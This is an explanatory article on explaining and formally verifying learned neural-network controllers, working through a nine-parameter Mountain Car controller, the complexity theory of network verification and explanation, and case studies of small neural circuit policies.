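# Explaining and verifying learned controllers, and whether small or constrained networks make it easier

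## What it means to explain, analyse and verify a learned controller

A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, that is trained rather than written by hand to steer a physical or simulated system. Control engineers first tried neural networks in the 1960s and returned to them in the 1980s and 1990s (Everett, 2021, *Neural Network Verification in Control*). Today researchers train them to drive cars, move robot arms and regulate power systems. The system being controlled is called the plant, and equations of motion describe how it responds. At each step the controller takes in the plant's state, such as its position and speed, and returns an action. Machine-learning researchers call a function from states to actions a policy.

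The controller and plant form a closed loop, because each action changes the state from which the controller computes the next action. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write the plant as x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), where x is the state and u the action, and the controller as u(t) = π(x(t)). Substituting the second equation into the first gives the whole loop as a single function of the state, x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))).

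A neural network repeats a simple calculation many times. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by stored numbers (weights), adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, each feeding the next, and the last layer outputs either an action or a score for each possible action.

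Training sets the controller's weights. In reinforcement learning, the controller acts, the plant moves to a new state, and the training program receives a numerical reward. The program adjusts the weights to increase the total reward. In imitation learning, the controller copies an expert, often a larger network. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, fits the controller to the expert's actions in states the expert visited. A refinement called DAgger also records what the expert would do in states the controller visits, so that the controller learns what to do after its own mistakes.

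Either way, the result is a list of numbers with no record of what each one is for. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that although a network's structure is opaque, the network follows a precise sequence of instructions, like any program, so its properties can in principle be formally proved.

### Three tasks, and who needs them

Explaining a controller means giving a person a usable account of why it acts as it does. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts explanations by whether they cover the whole policy, a stretch of behaviour, or one action in one state. The explanation can be the controller itself, if it is a short list of rules, or someone can construct one after training. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, warns that after-the-fact explanations may be useful without showing how the model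 works, just as people explain their decisions without showing how their brains work.

Analysis is more demanding than explanation. The analyst, or a tool, works out the controller's behaviour from its structure, including which inputs matter, where it switches from one action to another, and what a given neuron contributes. Formal verification is narrower and stricter than analysis. Someone states a property, such as "in this range of states the controller never accelerates", and a program either proves that it holds for every input in the range or finds an input that violates it.

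The tasks serve different people. In its guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes the needs of flight crews, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers from those of system designers, certification authorities and accident investigators. Crews want to know how the system reached a particular output, at a level of detail they can absorb. EASA sees no benefit in giving them real-time explanations in time-critical situations. Designers and investigators want insight into the design, partly to check that it has no unintended behaviours. EASA holds that both kinds of explanation depend on "learning assurance", a disciplined development process that gives confidence in the system's performance. It considers explainability impractical without that confidence, so even a very clear explanation cannot replace assurance.

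Lipton gives the most usable definition of what it means for a person to understand a model itself. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. Lipton notes that this covers both the amount of computation needed for one output and the size of the whole model. The two differ greatly in a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a chain of yes-or-no tests. A full tree ten tests deep contains 1,023 tests, but any single decision uses only ten of them, so a person could trace one action in a minute without knowing what the tree does for other inputs.

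No type of model is therefore inherently readable. Lipton argues that a linear model with a great many inputs, an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree could all be less transparent than a compact neural network. "Reasonable" time is subjective, though Lipton points out that human limits keep the range of disagreement to a few orders of magnitude.

### Small in which sense

Recommendations of small or "frugal" controllers conflate three design choices. The first is to use few neurons. The second is to use few connections, either by wiring the network sparsely from the start or by pruning it (removing weights after training). Neural circuit policies, small recurrent controllers whose layout follows the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, combine these two choices. The third is to restrict the kind of computation, for example to a single linear formula, a decision tree or a circuit of logic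 gates. A restricted controller can still be large, like the tree with 1,023 tests.

Size can also be measured in different units. A controller with two inputs, three outputs and two hidden layers of 16 ReLU neurons each has 32 hidden neurons, 336 weights and 35 biases. Pruning 90% of the weights leaves about 34 non-zero weights, though the number of neurons may not change. Storing each of the 371 parameters in one byte instead of four shrinks the file from 1,484 bytes to 371 but keeps every neuron and connection. Both operations make the controller "smaller", but there is no reason to expect them to help a reader or a proof tool to the same degree.

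*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) turns Lipton's two senses into measurements. Kohler and colleagues write each controller as a plain program, then time one decision and count the program's bytes. One of the programs they print is small enough to explain, analyse and verify by hand.

### A controller with nine numbers

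The plant is Mountain Car, a standard test problem described in the documentation of Gymnasium, a widely used library of such problems. A car sits in a valley and has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill. Its position p runs from −1.2 to 0.6, with the flag at 0.5, and its velocity v runs from −0.07 to 0.07, where negative values mean leftward motion. The controller can push left, do nothing or push right. At each step, the velocity changes by the push (−0.001, 0 or +0.001) minus 0.0025·cos(3p), the effect of gravity on the slope, and the position then changes by the new velocity. Gravity on the steepest part is 2.5 times as strong as the engine's push, so the car has to rock back and forth to gather speed.

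Kohler and colleagues obtained a linear controller for this task by imitating a neural network. It computes three scores and takes the action with the highest:

- push left: y0 = 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
- do nothing: y1 = −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63
- push right: y2 = −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

That is six weights and three biases. One decision costs six multiplications, six additions and two comparisons, so the controller is simulatable in both of Lipton's senses. Three states are enough to get a feel for it:

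| Position p | Velocity v | Left (y0) | Nothing (y1) | Right (y2) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.02 | 0.707 | −0.979 | 0.271 | push left |
| −0.5 | +0.02 | −0.526 | −0.076 | 0.600 | push right |
| −0.8 | −0.02 | 0.416 | −0.918 | 0.500 | push right |

The first two rows suggest that the controller pushes in the direction of motion. This explanation is short, matches what the task requires, and would let a person predict the controller's action in many states. Most people would stop there and feel they had understood the controller.

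The third row does not fit. At p = −0.8 the car is moving left and the controller pushes right.

Subtracting y2 from y0 shows why. The left push scores higher than the right push exactly when 1.732p − 39.067v + 0.521 is positive, or equivalently when v is below 0.0443p + 0.0133. The boundary between left and right is therefore a sloping line, not v = 0, and it is one of three straight lines that completely describe the controller on a chart of position against velocity. At p = −0.5, the controller pushes left only if the car is already moving left faster than about 0.009. When the car is at rest, the controller pushes right if p is below −0.30, which includes every starting position (Gymnasium starts the car at rest between −0.6 and −0.4). The controller does nothing only at high rightward speeds, above 0.067 at p = −0.5.

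Reading the raw weights would have been a poor substitute for this, because they exaggerate the importance of velocity. The velocity weight in y0 is about 32 times the position weight, but velocity never exceeds 0.07 in size, so its term contributes at most 2.16 to the score, compared with 1.16 for position. Lipton points out that linear weights in general look intuitive but depend heavily on how the inputs were prepared.

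### The same controller as a verification problem

Part of the explanation can be stated as a property: whenever v = −0.02, the controller pushes left. To check it, an engineer writes a query that, by convention, describes how the property could fail. The field's shared query language is VNN-LIB, which *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) formalises. A VNN-LIB query is a list of conditions on a network's inputs and outputs, and the tool looks for an input that meets all of them. Here the conditions are that p lies between −1.2 and 0.6, that v equals −0.02, and that y0 is no higher than y1 or no higher than y2. An input that meets them all is a counterexample. If none exists, the query is unsatisfiable and the property is proved.

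At v = −0.02, the margin of left over right is 1.732p + 1.302. It reaches zero at p ≈ −0.752, well inside the allowed positions, and to the left of that point the controller pushes right. So the property is false, and p = −0.8 is a counterexample. A tester who tried v = −0.02 only at the usual starting positions would have missed this, because the controller pushes left at all of them. An engineer can narrow the claim to positions from −0.7 upwards. Over that range, the margin over "right" is at least 0.089 and the margin over "do nothing" is at least 1.45. Both margins grow with p, so calculating them at p = −0.7 proves the narrower claim for infinitely many positions, which no amount of testing could do.

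The explanation was still good, but parts of it were false, and the person who found it persuasive could not tell which parts from the explanation alone.

This is harder for real networks because their scores bend wherever a ReLU switches on or off. The α,β-CROWN verifier that Li and colleagues describe first rewrites the property as "F(x) is positive for every x in a box". It then computes a linear lower bound on F over the whole box. If the lowest value of that bound is positive, the property is proved. If not, the bound may be too loose, so the tool splits the box into smaller ones, where the bounds fit more closely, and tries again. It can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. It returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown", which usually means that time ran out.

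Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on the annual contest between tools that verify neural networks. Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer, gets none if it runs out of time, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. When tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation must produce the counterexample.

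Even then, rounding can leave the result in doubt. Roy and colleagues note that solvers often treat networks as functions of exact real numbers, although computers run them in rounded arithmetic. At p = −0.7519 and v = −0.02, the printed controller still pushes left, but only by a margin of 0.00005, so rounding could make a tool report a violation there. Under the 2026 rules, a tool that reports a violation still earns its points if the output misses the failure condition by up to 0.0001, but that output cannot count as evidence against another tool that proved the property.

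### From one decision to the whole loop

The checks so far concern only the controller. Whether the car ever enters the states where the explanation fails depends on the closed loop, so checking this also requires the equations of motion. In a run starting from rest at p = −0.5, the controller first pushes right and the car stalls near p = −0.27, then swings back to the left. By the time the car has slowed to v = −0.02, at about p = −0.97, the controller is already pushing right, so the exception does occur in ordinary driving. It does no harm in this run, because the car turns round before it reaches the left-hand wall and has enough speed to reach the flag within the 200 steps allowed.

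A simulated run shows what happens from only one starting state. To prove something about a whole set of starting states, a tool has to compute the reachable set, meaning all the states the closed loop can get into from them, or a region certain to contain it. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) therefore treats verifying a trained network and verifying a control system, whose specification concerns the plant's states, as separate lines of research with separate tools. Everett explains that the closed-loop problem is harder because the network's output at one step influences its input at the next, so any overestimate compounds over time. After enough steps, the computed region can be too large to prove anything useful.

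Somebody also has to choose the property, because a proof tool cannot determine whether it is the right one to check. "Whenever v = −0.02, push left" was precise and had a definite answer, but its failure turned out to be harmless. Kohler and colleagues give the example of a simulated lunar lander, where a sensible query is whether any state close to the ground makes the controller push downwards. They add that designing queries to cover all the risks is an open problem.

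### Two claims about small controllers

A controller with nine numbers is easy for a person to understand and for a program to verify, but other controllers can be easy for one and hard for the other. A computer can work through a tree with 1,023 tests almost instantly, while a human reader would lose track. Conversely, a large network might follow "push the way you are moving" closely enough for an operator to predict it, yet have too many ReLUs for a verifier to finish in time. Kohler and colleagues point out that Bastani and colleagues in 2018 and Barceló and colleagues in 2020 nonetheless used the effort of verifying a controller to measure how interpretable it is.

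The case for small or constrained networks therefore rests on two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that people can more easily understand a controller with few neurons, few connections or a restricted kind of computation, and the only way to test this is to measure what they get right about it. The second is that verification tools can prove or disprove more properties of such a controller, or do so sooner.

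## What complexity theory says about small networks

Complexity theory sets bounds on how much work verification and explanation can take, whatever tool an engineer uses. It describes how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, which here means the network plus the property. A problem belongs to the class P if some algorithm solves every case of it in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps no larger than a fixed power of the problem's size. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm. Most researchers believe that none exists, and so that P differs from NP, but this is unproved, and the hardness results below assume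 it or something similar.

These bounds matter for small controllers because they cover whole families of networks at once, so a proof can show whether a restriction such as sparse wiring makes verification easy in principle. Researchers have proved that some ways of keeping a network small do make verification easy in principle, while with others it remains NP-complete.

### Why verification is NP-complete

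The Mountain Car query was one case of the general problem of deciding whether any input meets a given list of linear conditions on a network's inputs and outputs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early verifier for ReLU networks and argued that this problem is NP-complete.

Half of the proof consists in showing that the problem is in NP. Each ReLU is either on or off. Suppose someone supplies the state of every ReLU in the network, a list called an activation pattern. A checker can then take four steps:

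1. Replace every "on" neuron with its plain weighted sum and every "off" neuron with zero, which turns the whole network into one linear formula.
2. Add an inequality for each neuron, requiring its weighted sum to have the sign that the pattern claims.
3. Add the conditions from the query.
4. Solve the resulting system of linear inequalities.

Such a system is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. Any solution is an input that meets the query, so the activation pattern serves as the short proof. Katz and colleagues had proposed the input itself as the proof, but their argument didn't limit how many digits the input might need. Sälzer and Lange noticed this gap and, in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), supplied the version with activation patterns, which also provides the missing limit.

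The difficulty is finding the right pattern. A network with n ReLUs has 2^n patterns, so the controller with two hidden layers of 16 neurons has about 4.3 billion. Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs and therefore about 2 × 10^90 patterns.

A huge number of patterns does not prove that the problem is hard, since a clever algorithm might skip nearly all of them. The other half of the proof deals with this by building networks out of logic puzzles. In the puzzle called 3-SAT, a well-known NP-complete problem, each clause joins three true-or-false statements or their negations with "or", and the question is whether some assignment makes every clause true. Sälzer and Lange write true as 1 and false as 0, and turn the logic into arithmetic:

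- "not x" becomes 1 − x
- "x or y or z" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z)
- "and" becomes a sum, which equals the number of clauses only if every clause outputs 1

For example, a puzzle might have the clauses (A or B or C), (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D). If A, B, C and D are all false, the first clause outputs 0 and the other two output 1, for a total of 2. If B and C are true, all three output 1, for a total of 3. A verifier that checks whether the total can reach 3 is therefore checking whether the puzzle has a solution.

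The proof still has a gap because a network accepts any real number as input. Setting all four inputs to 0.5 also gives a total of 3, but doesn't solve the formula. Katz and colleagues added a few neurons to each input, meant to rule out values far from 0 and 1, but Sälzer and Lange showed that this check allows every value between 0 and 1. Their replacement check, ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, equals zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1. With that repair the proof holds, and a verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

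### Why the number of neurons misleads

For a network with few inputs, 2^n greatly overestimates the number of activation patterns that can occur. A ReLU in the first hidden layer switches where its weighted sum is zero. With two inputs, such as position and velocity, those points form a straight line in the input plane. If the lines are drawn one at a time, the tenth crosses at most nine earlier ones, which cut it into at most ten pieces, and each piece splits one existing region in two. Starting from a single region, 64 lines therefore give at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 64) = 2,081 regions. Inside each region the activation pattern is fixed and the network is linear, so almost none of the 2^64 patterns can occur.

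For a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of n ReLUs, the limit is C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d), where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n.

| Hidden neurons | Inputs | Activation patterns | Linear regions, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 2,081 |
| 128 | 2 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 8,257 |
| 64 | 4 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 679,121 |

Doubling the neurons roughly quadruples the limit, while going from two inputs to four multiplies it by 326. A layer with two inputs would need 1,165 neurons to match the limit of a layer with 64 neurons and four inputs. Comparing the two controllers by neuron count would therefore rank them in the wrong order.

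Extra layers multiply the possible number of regions. In the controller with two inputs and two hidden layers of 16, the first layer makes at most 137 regions. Inside each region, the neurons of the second layer are again linear functions of the inputs, so they cut it into at most 137 pieces. That gives at most 18,769 regions in place of 4.3 billion patterns, and a computer can solve one small linear program for each. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives the general growth rate. With d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n neurons each, the number of regions grows no faster than n^(hd). This bound is polynomial in the width but exponential in both the depth and the number of inputs.

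If the depth and the number of inputs are fixed, going through all the regions takes polynomial time. This helps with controllers that have two or three inputs, but the exponent grows with the number of inputs, and the method soon becomes too slow. Froese and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in general, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This hypothesis holds that 3-SAT takes exponential time, which is a stronger assumption than P differing from NP. The result applies even to networks with one hidden layer, and even to deciding whether the output is ever positive. Estimating the network's maximum output to within any constant factor is also NP-hard.

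Depth alone can make a controller hard to verify, even if it is narrow and has very few neurons. The function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) uses two ReLUs to fold the interval from 0 to 1 in half, sending both ends to 0 and the middle to 1. A network of 20 such layers has one input and 40 neurons, but 1,048,576 linear pieces. Froese and colleagues show that even with a single input, deciding whether the output is ever positive is NP-hard if the number of layers can grow.

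### Few neurons, sparse wiring and coarse numbers

Sälzer and Lange show that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however many inputs and linear neurons the network has. Each ReLU is either on or off, so ten ReLUs have 1,024 possible patterns, and verification requires at most 1,024 linear programs. The same reasoning applies to a larger network if most of its ReLUs stay on or stay off across the set of inputs being checked. Both cases need checking only for the unstable ReLUs, which can be either on or off within that set. A network with 300 ReLUs, ten of them unstable, therefore also requires at most 1,024 linear programs.

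Sparse wiring alone does not guarantee that a network will be easy to verify. Sälzer and Lange prove that verification remains NP-hard when every neuron has at most two non-zero incoming weights, which is about as sparse as a useful network can be. It also remains NP-hard when all weights and biases come from just three values: zero, one negative value and one positive value. Pruning a network or restricting its weights to fewer values may still help in a particular case, for instance by leaving fewer neurons that can switch.

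Verification is still NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer. Sälzer and Lange prove this by turning a puzzle with v statements and c clauses into a network with v inputs, one hidden layer of 2v + c ReLUs and one output. This is consistent with the region counts because the number of inputs grows with the puzzle. The theorem does not cover a one-layer controller whose only inputs are position and velocity.

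Quantisation also complicates verification. It rounds a network's weights and arithmetic to a few bits, often eight, to save memory and power. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) explain in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* that a proof about the original network does not carry over to the quantised one. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner had earlier found networks in practice that met a specification at one precision and violated it at another. Rounding also replaces the ReLU's two linear pieces with many flat steps, so a verifier can no longer reduce each neuron to two linear cases.

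Henzinger and colleagues later proved that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes, and researchers believe it is larger than NP. The three attributed the extra difficulty to the quantised networks themselves. On this reading, quantising a network so that it needs fewer resources to run makes it fundamentally harder to verify.

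The theorem is correct, but that reading of it is too broad. In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) show that the jump to PSPACE requires both a property language that can refer to individual bits and a problem that consists of a full-precision network plus a separately stated number of bits to round it to. That number can be enormous but short to write, such as "1,000,000 bits", and the hardness proof uses widths of this kind. For a network that is already quantised, verification is NP-complete whether the property is linear or refers to individual bits, as it is for exact arithmetic. With linear properties, it is NP-complete even if the number of bits is given separately.

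Verifying an 8-bit controller is therefore in the same complexity class as verifying its full-precision original, but it requires tools that model the rounding, and in 2020 those tools could handle only much smaller networks. If the controller has very few inputs, rounding can make verification trivial. Two 8-bit inputs have 65,536 possible combinations, so a computer can run the controller on every one, but four inputs have 4.3 billion.

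### Interpretability as a computing cost

Complexity theorists have applied the same approach to explanation. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) propose calling one kind of model more interpretable than another if answering questions about its decisions takes less computation. They study models with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output.

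A made-up braking rule illustrates the questions. It adds 3 points for an obstacle, 2 for a wet road, 1 for darkness and 1 for a downhill slope, and brakes if the total is at least 5. On a wet, level road at night with an obstacle ahead, the total is 6 and the car brakes. The *minimum change required* is the smallest number of inputs that must change to flip the decision. Here it is one, because the total would be 4 if the road were dry. A *sufficient reason* is a set of inputs whose current values guarantee the decision whatever the other inputs are. The obstacle and the wet road form one, since they contribute 5 points. No single input is enough, so the smallest sufficient reason has two inputs.

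A program can answer both questions quickly for a linear rule like this one. It ranks the inputs by how strongly each pushes towards the decision and works down the list. This method fails for a neural network because the effect of one input depends on the others. Barceló and colleagues prove that finding the minimum change is NP-complete for ReLU networks but takes polynomial time for linear models and decision trees.

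Some questions are hard even for a single decision tree. Finding the smallest sufficient reason for a decision, for example, is NP-complete. The tests on the path that led to the decision are a sufficient reason, but some of them may involve inputs that don't matter, and a much shorter reason may exist that follows no single path. Finding it means searching through combinations of inputs.

All these questions concern one decision at a time. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) added versions that concern the whole model. The global version of a sufficient reason is a set of inputs that determines the output in every situation, so the remaining inputs never matter. The table combines these results with those of Barceló and colleagues.

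| Question | Linear model | Decision tree | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes that flip one decision | P | P | NP-complete |
| Is a given set a sufficient reason for one decision? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason for one decision | P | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Smallest set that settles every decision | coNP-complete | P | coNP-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the unknown inputs give "yes"? | #P-complete | P | #P-complete |

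The class coNP is the counterpart of NP in which "no" answers have short proofs. Problems complete for Σ₂ᵖ would probably remain hard even for a machine that could answer any NP question in one step. #P consists of the counting versions of NP problems, and researchers believe it is harder still.

The third and fourth rows rank linear models and trees in opposite orders. In the braking rule, darkness is irrelevant to the wet-road decision, but it changes the decision when there is an obstacle on a dry downhill road, because it raises the total from 4 to 5. To find out whether a minor input ever matters, a program has to look for a combination of the other weights that falls just short of the threshold. With many inputs, this becomes the subset-sum problem, which is also NP-complete. For trees, the global question is easier than finding the smallest reason for a single decision, because its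 answer is unique. Bassan and colleagues prove that every model has exactly one minimal set of inputs that settles all its decisions, so a program can discard inputs one by one, in any order, and always end up with the same set. By contrast, a single decision can have exponentially many minimal reasons, and the program has to find the smallest.

The fourth row also weakens the case for replacing a network with a linear formula. Explaining an individual decision takes little computation with the formula, but this global question is in the same complexity class for the formula as for a network with hidden layers.

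Barceló and colleagues show that coarse weights help in one case. If the weights are small whole numbers, the counting question in the last row becomes tractable for linear models, though not for networks.

### Shallow networks, small ensembles and realistic inputs

The table's entries for networks hold even for networks with only a few layers, so they don't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones. To do that, Barceló and colleagues used parameterised complexity, which studies whether a problem's difficulty can be confined to one quantity that is small in practice. Here that quantity is k, the number of inputs allowed to change. An algorithm whose running time is 2^k times the size of the network is practical for small k, but one whose running time is the size to the power k soon becomes impractical as k grows. Problems that seem to allow only the slower kind of algorithm fall into a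 hierarchy of levels, each presumably harder than the one below.

Barceló and colleagues place the minimum-change question in such a hierarchy. It is no higher than level 10 for networks with 6 layers, and at least as hard as anything in level 11 for networks with 36 layers. So if the levels are distinct, the 6-layer networks are easier to explain in this sense. This is the main theoretical result in favour of shallow networks, but it is narrow. It assumes weights with few digits, and the smallest "deep" network it covers has 36 layers, whereas the ACAS Xu networks have 8. It does not show whether two hidden layers are better than four.

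Another way to build a model from small parts is to let several simple models vote. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) shows that explaining the vote is intractable for all five types of explanation it examines, even if every member has a constant size. Reducing the number of members helps if they are trees, except for finding the smallest sufficient reason, which is already NP-complete for one tree. Each tree sends an input to one of its leaves, so a program can go through every combination of one leaf per tree. Three trees with 50 leaves each have 125,000 combinations, while twenty trees with 8 leaves each have about 10^18, although the total number of leaves is nearly the same. Bassan and colleagues therefore advise using a few deep trees rather than many shallow ones.

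With linear models, two members are enough to make most of these questions intractable. The proof again uses subset-sum. Roughly, one threshold can require a weighted sum to be at least some value and another can require it to be at most that value, so satisfying both means finding inputs whose weighted sum equals that value exactly. Each formula is as readable as the braking rule, and the difficulty comes entirely from combining them.

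A sufficient reason has to hold for every combination of the remaining inputs, including combinations that no vehicle will ever meet. One remedy is to count only realistic inputs, using a second model to identify them. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) shows that the difficulty of explaining a controller then depends mainly on how hard the second model is to explain. If the second model is a neural network, finding an explanation for a decision tree, which otherwise takes polynomial time, can become NP-hard. If the second model is also a tree, a program can efficiently merge the two into a single tree, so finding an explanation still takes polynomial time.

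### Worst cases and ordinary controllers

An NP-hardness proof needs only some networks in a family to be hard, and these proofs use networks built to encode logic problems. There is no particular reason to expect training to produce such networks. Katz and colleagues stress that performance in practice can be much better than the worst case. On the ACAS Xu networks, their verifier could ignore or discard many of the ReLUs during its search, which cut the search space by a factor of ten or more. It proved, for example, that one of the networks, which has 2^300 activation patterns by the crude count, always outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

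The classes also describe how the amount of computation grows with problem size, which is of limited use to someone with one particular controller. A polynomial-time algorithm can still take far too long. With six inputs and three hidden layers of 64 neurons, the growth rate of n^(hd) gives 64^18, or about 3 × 10^32. Conversely, a program can solve a small enough NP-complete problem by trying every possibility. A tree with ten yes-or-no inputs, for example, has only 1,024 possible sufficient reasons for any decision. Only experiments can show how long real verifiers take on real controllers.

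The claim that the hard cases have no polynomial-time algorithm is a conjecture. If P equaled NP, all the problems in the first four rows of the explanation table could be solved in polynomial time, and so could verifying linear properties of ReLU networks.

Barceló and colleagues state that their measure is not a definitive notion of interpretability, since most definitions refer to what people understand. By their measure, a linear rule with 500 inputs is interpretable for single decisions because a program can find the smallest sufficient reason for a decision almost instantly, even if that reason lists 200 inputs.

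## Case studies of small controllers opened up for inspection

Several research groups have examined a trained controller and described what its parts do. The boldest claims concern the neural circuit policy (NCP), a sparsely wired network modelled on the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. Its developers said in 2020 that they could identify the role of every neuron in an NCP that steered a car. NCPs are recurrent networks, meaning that each neuron carries a value (its state) from one step to the next, so the controller's action depends on earlier inputs as well as the current one.

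### A worm's reflex retrained to park a rover

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 8,000 connections between them, called synapses. When someone taps its dish, the worm moves forwards or backwards, and biologists have traced the circuit behind this reflex. In *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed to Learn Simple Robotic Control?*, Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2018) built a computer model of the circuit with 11 neurons and 28 synapses, kept its wiring and retrained its parameters for other tasks. Touch sensors receive the inputs, interneurons pass signals among themselves, and motor neurons set the output.

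The group trained the circuit by random search, which repeatedly made small random changes to the parameters, ran the controller, and kept the changes if the controller did better. The circuit learned to balance a pendulum, drive the car in the Mountain Car task, make a simulated animal run and park a wheeled robot. For the parking task it had four inputs: a start signal, the robot's two position coordinates and its heading.

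To see what each neuron did, the researchers coloured the parking path by that neuron's activity. A neuron called AVA was highly active in right turns, and one called AVB in left turns. These roles are plausible, but the researchers had built in much of this pattern before training, by connecting the outputs so that AVA drove the motor neurons for turning right and going forward, and AVB those for turning left and going forward. The plots confirm that training used these connections, but they don't show that the neurons developed roles nobody had assigned.

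Hasani and colleagues also proposed a measure of how much a neuron contributes to an output. They plot the neuron's activity against the motor neuron's over a run and take the slope between successive points. The slope is positive when both activities rise or both fall, and negative when one rises while the other falls. They classify the neuron as a positive contributor if positive slopes dominate, as an opponent if negative slopes dominate, and otherwise as switching between the two. For the right-turn motor neuron, they classified AVA and two other neurons as positive contributors, three as opponents, and AVB as switching.

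The printed rule mistakenly calls a neuron positive if it has more than half as many positive slopes as negative ones, and negative in the reverse case, so a neuron with 60 positive and 40 negative slopes gets both labels. The researchers presumably meant a clear majority. A larger problem is that the measure records only that activities move together, which can happen without either neuron affecting the other. If the heading input feeds both a neuron and the motor neuron, their activities may rise together even if no signal passes between them. Switching the neuron off and parking the robot again would show whether that neuron affects the motor neuron.

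The group also trained circuits with the same numbers of neurons and synapses but random wiring. On the pendulum task, these scored 138 on average, compared with 866 for the worm's wiring. Controllers of equal size can therefore differ greatly in what they learn. The comparison measured only performance, so it does not show whether the random circuits were also harder to interpret.

### The driving controller with 19 neurons

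In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (2020), Lechner, Hasani and colleagues moved from the rover to a car that steers from camera images. Hasani's doctoral dissertation, *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments* (2020), is the fullest account of the work.

The system's convolutional layers slide small filters over the picture and reduce it to 32 numbers called features. The NCP then turns the features into a steering command. The features are its sensory layer, which is followed by layers of 12 interneurons, 6 command neurons and a single motor neuron. The last three layers contain the 19 neurons, and 253 synapses link these neurons to the features and to each other.

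A program draws this network's connections at random within a template, whereas the 2018 controller copied a particular worm circuit. Under the template, each layer feeds the next, every neuron receives at least one input, and the command neurons also feed one another. The program also decides at random whether each synapse excites or inhibits.

The neurons are more elaborate than ReLUs. If x is a neuron's state, the equation behind Hasani's program is

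C·dx/dt = g·(x_rest − x) + Σ w_j·s_j·(E_j − x)

The first term pulls the neuron back towards its resting value, x_rest. Each synapse j adds a pull towards a value E_j. The strength of that pull is the synapse's weight w_j times s_j, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how active the sending neuron is. C sets how sluggish the neuron is. Collecting the terms in x shows that the neuron approaches its target with a time constant of

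τ = C / (g + Σ w_j·s_j)

Suppose that C = 1, g = 1 and x_rest = 0, and that the neuron has one synapse with w = 3 and E = 1. While the sending neuron is silent, τ is 1 and the receiving neuron's state moves towards 0. When the sending neuron is fully active, τ drops to 0.25 and the target rises to 3/4. The input changes both the target and how fast the state approaches it. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-Constant Networks*, call such time constants "liquid". One neuron of this kind can do more than one ReLU can, but it is also harder to explain, so neuron counts are a poor guide to which of two networks is easier to explain when they use different kinds of neuron.

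For the road tests, the team recorded about 94 minutes of human driving on a private test track and used three quarters of it for training. Each network learned by imitation to output the curvature of the human driver's path. The team then let each network steer a car round the same track at a constant 4.47 metres per second, first with clean images and then with increasing amounts of random noise. The comparison networks were a large convolutional network without memory (CNN) and two recurrent networks of 64 neurons each: a standard long short-term memory network (LSTM) and a continuous-time recurrent network (CT-RNN). The recurrent networks all had the same type of image-processing front end.

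| Network | Front-end parameters | Recurrent neurons | Synapses | Recurrent parameters | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 5,068,900 | none | none | none | 5,068,900 |
| LSTM | 79,420 | 64 | 24,640 | 24,897 | 104,317 |
| CT-RNN | 79,420 | 64 | 6,112 | 6,273 | 85,693 |
| NCP | 79,420 | 19 | 253 | 1,065 | 80,485 |

As the noise grew, the NCP left the road less often than the other networks. In a separate offline test on recordings from public roads around Boston, its squared error was 3.22, compared with 3.17 for the LSTM and 4.28 for the CNN. These differences mean little because the results varied so much between test sets.

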